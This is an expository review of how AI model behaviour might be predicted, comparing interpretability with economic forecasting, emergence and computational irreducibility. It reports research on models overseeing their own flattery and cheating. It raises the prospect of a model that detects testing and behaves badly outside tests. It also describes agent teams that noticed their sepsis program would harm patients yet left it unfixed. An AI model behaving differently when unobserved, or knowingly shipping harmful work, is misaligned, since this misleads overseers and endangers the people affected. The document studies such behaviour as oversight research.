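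In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that their team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks compute. The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that resembles it, and tries the simplest method first, which may be prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. This guards against spending years studying components that don't help predict anything. Gao's worry about methods that work for unknown reasons still applies, because the measurable task may differ from the real problem in a way that makes the method fail on the real problem.

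### Models that predict themselves

Researchers can also train a model to forecast its own behaviour, which doesn't require a person to understand its internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer "yes" or "no" to almost 37,000 claims about how prompt edits would affect its responses. The same training worked on a much larger Qwen model.

The training carried over to a different test. A user described a personal dispute and gave an opinion on who was in the wrong, and the researchers asked the model whether it would have judged differently without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its judgement and 9% of those where it hadn't. On new claims about ordinary conversations, both trained models scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversation.

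This could mean that the models had learned to use information about their own workings, or just that they had been trained on many examples of their own behaviour. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that either had special access to its own workings. Training the models to explain their behaviour in full sentences was less successful. Their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

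*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), by contrast, presents evidence that sharing a model's weights helps an observer answer questions about its behaviour. The study added a separate role, the observer, to a Qwen model with 27 billion weights and trained it to answer questions about what the model had done or would do. Across tests for flattery, cheating and similar faults, the observer scored 0.907 on average. An outside model reading the transcripts scored 0.828, an activation oracle 0.796, and the original model 0.776 when asked directly. The evidence for sharing weights comes from two larger outside models, which had the same training as the observer but scored only 0.684 and 0.647.

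The gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because both of those outside models did worse than the one without such training and may have responded badly to the training. When the observer had to reason in writing and then state a probability, it did only about as well as an outside model reading the transcript. The two studies also asked partly different questions, since the observer mostly judged what the model had already done, while Karvonen and colleagues asked what a model would do after an edit.

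### Forecasting contests between economic models

Economists have run the same kind of contest for much longer. On one side are models that start from the choices of households and firms. The usual opponent is a vector autoregression, which knows nothing about individuals and predicts each economic series from the recent past of all of them:

*yₜ* = *c* + *A*₁*yₜ*₋₁ + … + *Aₚyₜ*₋*ₚ* + error.

Here *yₜ* is the list of series in quarter *t*, and the *A*'s are tables of numbers that an economist estimates from past data. This equation is a behavioural baseline for an economy.

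For years, economic models built from individual choices forecast badly. Smets and Wouters changed these models' reputation with *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (2007), in which they fitted a model with forward-looking households and firms, and slowly adjusting prices and wages, to seven US economic time series. Its forecasts matched those of a good statistical model one quarter ahead and beat them over horizons of up to three years.

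In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) gave the same type of model only the data that forecasters had at the time. Its forecasts were competitive with those of a statistical model and with the judgement of the Federal Reserve's staff. But all the forecasts of inflation and growth were very poor in absolute terms during the calm years before 2008, so the model's relative success didn't mean much.

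Agent-based models go further in building up from the parts. They simulate large numbers of people and firms that follow simple rules, without assuming that anyone chooses perfectly. *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulated Austria's economy with millions of agents, and its forecasts were competitive with both standard types of model. In *Quantitative agent-based models*, a review largely of his own work, Farmer (2025) says that whether these models can do better than the standard ones is still an open question. One obstacle is that the data series economists normally use to fit models of a whole economy contain only about 500 bytes of information, by a student's estimate, and a typical model has 40 or 50 numbers to estimate from them. Agent-based models can also use records of individual households and firms.

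The most impressive forecast in the review is for the first pandemic lockdown in Britain. On 8 May 2020, Pichler and colleagues, including Farmer, predicted that the economy would shrink by 21.5% in the second quarter. The revised figure was 22.1%, so the forecast was off by 0.6 percentage points. An equation fitted to earlier quarters would have been based on data that included no lockdown.

The model calculated each industry's output, day by day, as

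output = the smallest of what its workers, its orders and its stocks of essential inputs allow.

Industry experts had judged which inputs were essential to each industry. A steelworks, for example, can't operate without iron and energy but can do without its canteen for two months. Farmer reports that the model would have been much less accurate without these judgements. He admits to some luck in the details, and one success is a small sample. He also says the model is barely agent-based, because nobody in it makes decisions. The forecast came from knowing how the industries depend on one another, which is closer to knowing a network's circuits than its neurons.

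### Why a poor forecaster can still be useful

A model can be right about the effect of a policy and still forecast badly. Suppose that house prices depend on lending rules, *x*, and on everything else, *u*:

*y* = *βx* + *u*.

A forecaster who knows *β* exactly can still get prices wrong, because other events change *u*. But if the rules change from *x* to *x*′ and *u* stays the same, prices change by *β*(*x*′ − *x*), whatever the value of *u*. If a stricter rule lowers prices by 4% while other events typically move them by 10%, the price forecast will usually look poor even though the advice about the rule is sound. A model can also forecast well but be wrong about the effect of a policy, as the Phillips curve was.

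Monetary policy can make a good economic model forecast inflation badly. A central bank that knows how to control inflation will counteract every rise it foresees, so the changes that remain will be unpredictable. Edge and Gürkaynak therefore argue that forecasting in calm years is a poor test of a model. They add that a wrong model may forecast just as badly, so a poor record isn't evidence for a model.

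Farmer describes a model that simulated households in the Washington DC housing market until 2010, starting from conditions in 1997. Simulated prices peaked earlier and higher than real ones, and about 60% of simulated households owned their homes, when the real share was between 65% and 70%. When the researchers reran the model with lending rules fixed as they were in 1997, the housing bubble almost disappeared. Holding interest rates at their initial level only made the bubble smaller. Several European central banks now use models of this type to study lending policy, but the accuracy of the results depends on whether simulated households respond to stricter lending as real ones would.

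This defence helps interpretability less. The contest that Karvonen and colleagues ran was already about interventions, and the tools didn't improve the answers. An unforeseen *u* is also a weak excuse, because the researchers held the rest of the prompt fixed and measured rates over many responses. Someone with access to a network can also usually make the change and observe the result.

Knowledge of a model's internals is more useful when making the change is expensive or dangerous. Testers can't give a model a real opportunity to kill someone, and a developer would rather know what a new training dataset will do before paying to train on it. Persona vectors are one attempt to predict the effects of training data. Their predictions should be compared with the results of a cheap trial, in which the developer trains a smaller model on the same data and watches how it behaves.

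## Which emergent properties block prediction

A developer who tests a smaller model can draw the wrong conclusions about a larger one if the larger model does things that the smaller one never does. Many writers call such behaviour emergent, and Hendrycks and Hiscott cite emergence in arguing against studying components. But the word has at least four meanings, and under most of them a network's behaviour could still be predicted from its parts.

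### Four meanings of "emergent"

The physicist P. W. Anderson argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that each science needs its own ideas, even if everything obeys the laws of physics. He wrote that psychology is not applied biology. In this sense, a property is emergent if it appears only at a higher level. A single water molecule has no pressure, but a tank of water does. Emergent properties of this kind usually make prediction easier. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that engineers can build a bridge without using quantum mechanics.

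Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a property of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the outside conditions and the rules for the system's parts, but only by simulation. His example is the Game of Life, in which every cell of an endless grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, spreads and throws off debris in a way that no known formula predicts. People ran it to find out whether it grows for ever, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. The definition doesn't depend on human limits, since a being that calculated far faster than we do would still have to run the steps.

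Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds a second condition, that the system's large-scale states can be described briefly. Without this condition, patternless noise could count as emergent merely because nobody can derive it any faster.

A property is strongly emergent if it cannot be deduced from a system's parts even in principle, so knowledge of the parts could not predict it. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He lists neural networks among the systems whose high-level properties can be deduced from the low level, though perhaps with great difficulty. A language model computes its score for each possible next token by arithmetic on its weights and input. That arithmetic would produce the same scores even if the model were conscious and Chalmers were right about consciousness. Strong emergence therefore does not appear to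 block prediction of what a network does.

In AI research, "emergent" often describes an ability that appears suddenly as models get larger. Extrapolating from the test scores of smaller models can fail to predict such an ability, but examining those models' components may still predict it if the components were changing before the scores did.

Weak emergence is the more general obstacle for someone who knows the components. They can still predict the network's behavior, but only by running the network or simulating it step by step. This matters most when a question covers more inputs than anyone could run, or when a realistic run would be dangerous.

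### Schelling's model of segregation

The best-known example of this kind in social science comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. His *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) describes a simulation in which members of two groups choose where to live based on who lives around them.

A small version has a grid of 16 cells, with six A households, six B households and four empty cells. A household's neighbours are the households directly above, below, left and right. It is content unless neighbours of the other type outnumber those of its own, so every household would accept an even mix. At each step, we scan the grid row by row from the top, left to right, for the first discontented household that would be content in one of the empty cells, and move it to the first such cell.

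| Start | After 5 moves | After 10 moves | A different start |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A B . A` | `B A A A` | `B B A A` | `A A B B` |
| `B A B .` | `B B . .` | `B B A A` | `B . . A` |
| `. B A B` | `. B A B` | `B B A .` | `B . . A` |
| `A . B A` | `A . B A` | `. . . A` | `A A B B` |

At the start, all 12 pairs of neighbours are mixed. After ten moves everyone is content, and only three of the 15 pairs are mixed. In the last column, the same households begin in a ring around the edge. Each has one neighbour of each type, so nobody moves and half the pairs stay mixed. Someone who knew only the households' preferences couldn't predict which outcome would occur, but if they also knew the starting positions, they could work through the moves to find out.

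The exact map is harder to predict than the general tendency. Economists have since used probability theory to show, without simulating every move, that segregation tends to appear and persist in some versions of the model.

Inferring the properties of the parts from the behavior of the whole is also risky. Schelling (1969), in *Models of Segregation*, asks how much a segregated map reveals about what individuals want. An observer who saw only the grid after ten moves might wrongly conclude that the households refuse to live in mixed areas. In a society, as in a network, a mechanism that reproduces a pattern may not be the one that caused it. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an admiring note, says the model has nothing to do with how racial segregation began in America.

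### Traders who make random offers

In Schelling's model, the outcome depends on what individuals want and where they start. In 1993 the economists Gode and Sunder showed that a market can produce an orderly result even when its traders have almost no intelligence. Page (2012), in *Aggregation in agent-based models of economies*, describes a simple market of this sort. Half the traders own ten apples each and the other half own ten bananas each. A trader's satisfaction is

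√(apples × bananas),

so everyone would like some of both. Traders meet in random pairs, one of them makes a random offer, and the trade goes ahead if both prefer it.

Suppose an apple owner gives up two apples for six bananas. The apple owner then has a satisfaction of √(8 × 6), or about 6.9, and the banana owner has √(2 × 4), or about 2.8. Both started at zero, so both agree to the deal even though it is lopsided. Another pair may strike the opposite bargain. Because the two groups mirror each other, the average price is one apple for one banana, which is also the efficient price, although none of the traders tried to find it.

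Each trader consists of a random number generator and a rule for accepting offers, so examining one trader wouldn't reveal the price. But someone who knew that both sides must agree to a trade, and what each group owned, could calculate the average price without a simulation. The price is emergent in Anderson's sense and still easy to forecast. It is predictable because of the rules for combining the parts, and knowing more about how traders pick their offers would add little. The traders do need some intelligence, though, since each must identify which bundle it prefers.

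### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that smaller language models lacked and larger ones had, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating the smaller models' results. Krakauer and colleagues take an example from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci. On sums with three-digit numbers, accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

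In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is. If an answer has four digits and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

probability that the whole answer is right = *p*⁴.

The table applies this formula in reverse to the figures from the survey.

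| Weights | Whole answers right | Implied share of digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

Accuracy per digit improves gradually, by about 22 points over the first doubling in model size and another 41 over the next four or so doublings. These implied figures are rough because they treat digits as independent, whereas carrying links the digits in a real sum. But they show how steady progress on individual steps can look like a leap when only fully correct answers count.

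The dispute was still open in 2025. Krakauer and colleagues report that other studies have questioned how widely the reply applies. Another explanation for the apparent jumps is that larger models are better at learning from examples in the prompt and, after further training, at following instructions. If so, one gradual improvement might produce apparent jumps on many different tests. Forecasters need a measure that rises smoothly before the ability appears, such as the number of correct digits in arithmetic, but deception has no equally obvious unit.

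Krakauer and colleagues think that most of this debate misuses the word. In their view, a surprising test score is never enough. A network has an emergent ability only if its internal organisation has changed in a way that permits a new, shorter description, one that predicts its behaviour without reference to single weights. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- adding more parts produces a new internal organisation;
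- the organisation changes abruptly, as when water freezes;
- the network uses a compressed representation of its data;
- it develops new basic units in which to encode regularities;
- abilities from one task carry over to others.

They are especially cautious about claims of emergence in systems that learn. A quartz crystal produces electricity under pressure because of how simple atoms interact, without anyone designing it to. A language model, by contrast, absorbs enormous amounts of human knowledge through training that adjusts each weight separately. Its sudden success at a task may then be no more mysterious than a program that starts working once someone writes its last loop.

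The candidates for emergence that Krakauer and colleagues find most promising involve evidence from inside a network. One is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves alone and formed an internal record of the board. They regard this case as unproven, partly because a later study described the record as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

Under this definition, an emergent ability would be easier to forecast once somebody had found the right variables, although people usually associate emergence with surprise. An ability that appears without warning also need not be emergent.

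### Progress that test scores did not show

The small modular-addition network that Bushnaq singled out is the clearest case of gradual change behind a sudden improvement. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. Thousands of training steps later, its performance on unseen pairs improved sharply, a pattern researchers call grokking.

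Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network does the sum. It treats numbers as positions on a circle, much as a clock does. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is an angle of 270° and 5 is an angle of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn and 60°, so the answer is 2. The network combines angles using the identity

cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v*,

and it uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency.

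Once the researchers knew which frequencies mattered, they could measure how far the mechanism had developed at earlier stages of training. First, they removed everything except the key frequencies and recorded how well the network performed. Then they removed only the key frequencies and recorded how much worse it became on the pairs it had memorised. By both measures, the circular method grew steadily from about step 1,400 to step 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs remained poor. That performance improved afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

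Someone who tracked these measures during training would have known that a general method was forming. But Nanda and colleagues could define the measures only because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network. The measures also didn't show in advance when the jump would come.

There is much less evidence for large language models. Krakauer and colleagues mention one study in which a sharp fall in a language model's error coincided with new internal structure for grammar. A change that happens at the same time as the improvement explains it but can't be used to predict it. To repeat the modular-addition result, researchers would need to know what mechanism to look for before the model acquired the ability. They may know this if smaller models already have a weak form of the ability, but probably not if no model has it yet.

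### Exact and coarse forecasts

Ball applied Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility to neural networks. An irreducible process has no shortcut, so all this effort to predict a network's behavior might seem pointless. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) illustrates a shortcut with a population of bacteria that doubles every generation. Adding the new cells one by one takes over a million additions for 20 generations. Doubling the total each generation takes 20 steps, and the formula 2ⁿ takes fewer still.

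Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction. One version of irreducibility rests on the proof that no single method can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. There could still be many separate methods, each reliable for a large class of cases. Other versions concern processes that run towards infinity, or answers that have to be exact.

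Ordinary forecasts are less demanding. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened each day, then averages those totals over all the days. A perfect score is zero. Suppose two forecasters each call six of ten rainy days correctly. If the first was 60% sure every time and the second was 90% sure, the first scores 0.48 and the second 0.66. Neither could reliably say whether it would rain on a given day, but the first forecaster's probabilities were more useful.

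Physicists have shown that an irreducible process can become predictable when one asks for less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied rows of black and white cells in which each new row depends on the one before. One of these systems, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can. They grouped cells into blocks and looked for a rule that the blocks follow. Such a rule has to satisfy

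*H*(*A*(*x*)) = *A*(*F*(*x*)),

where *x* is the state of all the cells, *F* runs the true rule for a fixed number of steps, *A* summarises the cells as blocks, and *H* is the rule for blocks. Summarising first and then predicting has to give the same answer as running the system and then summarising.

They found block rules for systems of every type, including rule 110. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) suggests on this basis that a predictive theory may just depend on finding the right level of description. This is a little too optimistic. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example of a coarse version of rule 110 is rule 0, under which every block immediately turns white and stays white. Predicting this is easy, and the prediction is correct, but it leaves out almost everything that makes rule 110 interesting.

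Page uses the same condition for economic models and shows how easily it fails. Five people stand in a circle and each votes 0 or 1. A person switches only if both neighbours disagree with them. If two people standing side by side vote 1 and the rest vote 0, nothing changes. If one person stands between the two who vote 1, the number of 1s falls from two to one and then to zero. The total starts at two in both cases, so the current total alone can't predict the next one.

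Chess programs are a common example of a useful coarse forecast. An amateur can't predict a strong program's moves without running it, but can safely predict that it will win. Chess ratings even put a number on this:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is the program's lead in rating points. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91 per game, with a draw counting as half a point.

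Those ratings come from past games, so this is a behavioural baseline. To make the same forecast from the program's internals, a researcher would have to discover that it searches through possible moves and gives high values to winning positions. Some defenders of interpretability hope to make similar forecasts about safety. If researchers found a computation that checks whether a model is being tested, and altering its result made the model behave badly, they could expect bad behaviour outside tests without predicting the model's exact sentences.

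Critics reply that coarse forecasts of complex systems tend to be narrow, and that details the summary omits may start to matter in a new environment. Irreducibility may well prevent anyone from predicting the exact text of a long conversation without running the model, but a summary of the model's goals might still satisfy Page's condition. Researchers have to test that for each summary and each range of situations.

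### Behaviour that the weights do not settle

A network's weights determine how it responds to an input, but they don't determine which inputs it will get. This matters more when a model works as an agent, because what it does affects what it reads next:

next input = *E*(current input, *M*(current input), *u*).

Here *M* is the model, *E* is the environment, including the model's tools and any other agents, and *u* is whatever users and outside events contribute. Even a perfect account of *M* leaves *E* and *u* unknown. Segerie's system that cooks whatever is in the recipe book is a simple case. Teams of agents are harder, because each agent's environment includes other agents that respond to it.

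*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model with identical weights. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

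In the teams, a manager divided the work among eight programmers who couldn't contact one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where the agents had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's behaviour on its own nor its team's behaviour on another task reliably predicted how the team would perform.

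Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological effect in which bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in a team were less likely to test the complete program on real data. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they more often kept to their own part of the job. This is reasonable enough for one agent, since developers train models to follow instructions and stay within their assigned role.

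A statistical analysis supports this explanation. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. The difference shrank to four points after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. The analysis is correlational, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether these behaviours occurred. In the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap.

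The experiments that changed the teams are stronger evidence. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents. It worked less well for Opus 4.6 in the news task, where a gap of about eight points remained.

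Anyone with the weights and the complete set-up could run the team and observe the gap, so it isn't strongly emergent. A forecaster doesn't always need a full simulation either, because the division of work provides information that studying a single member would not, as does the rule in Gode and Sunder's market that both sides must agree. If nobody is responsible for checking the finished program, a forecaster has reason to expect that nobody will check it. All the models in the study were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may divide responsibility differently. To know how a team will behave, an operator has to test that team with the roles and lines of communication it will have at work.
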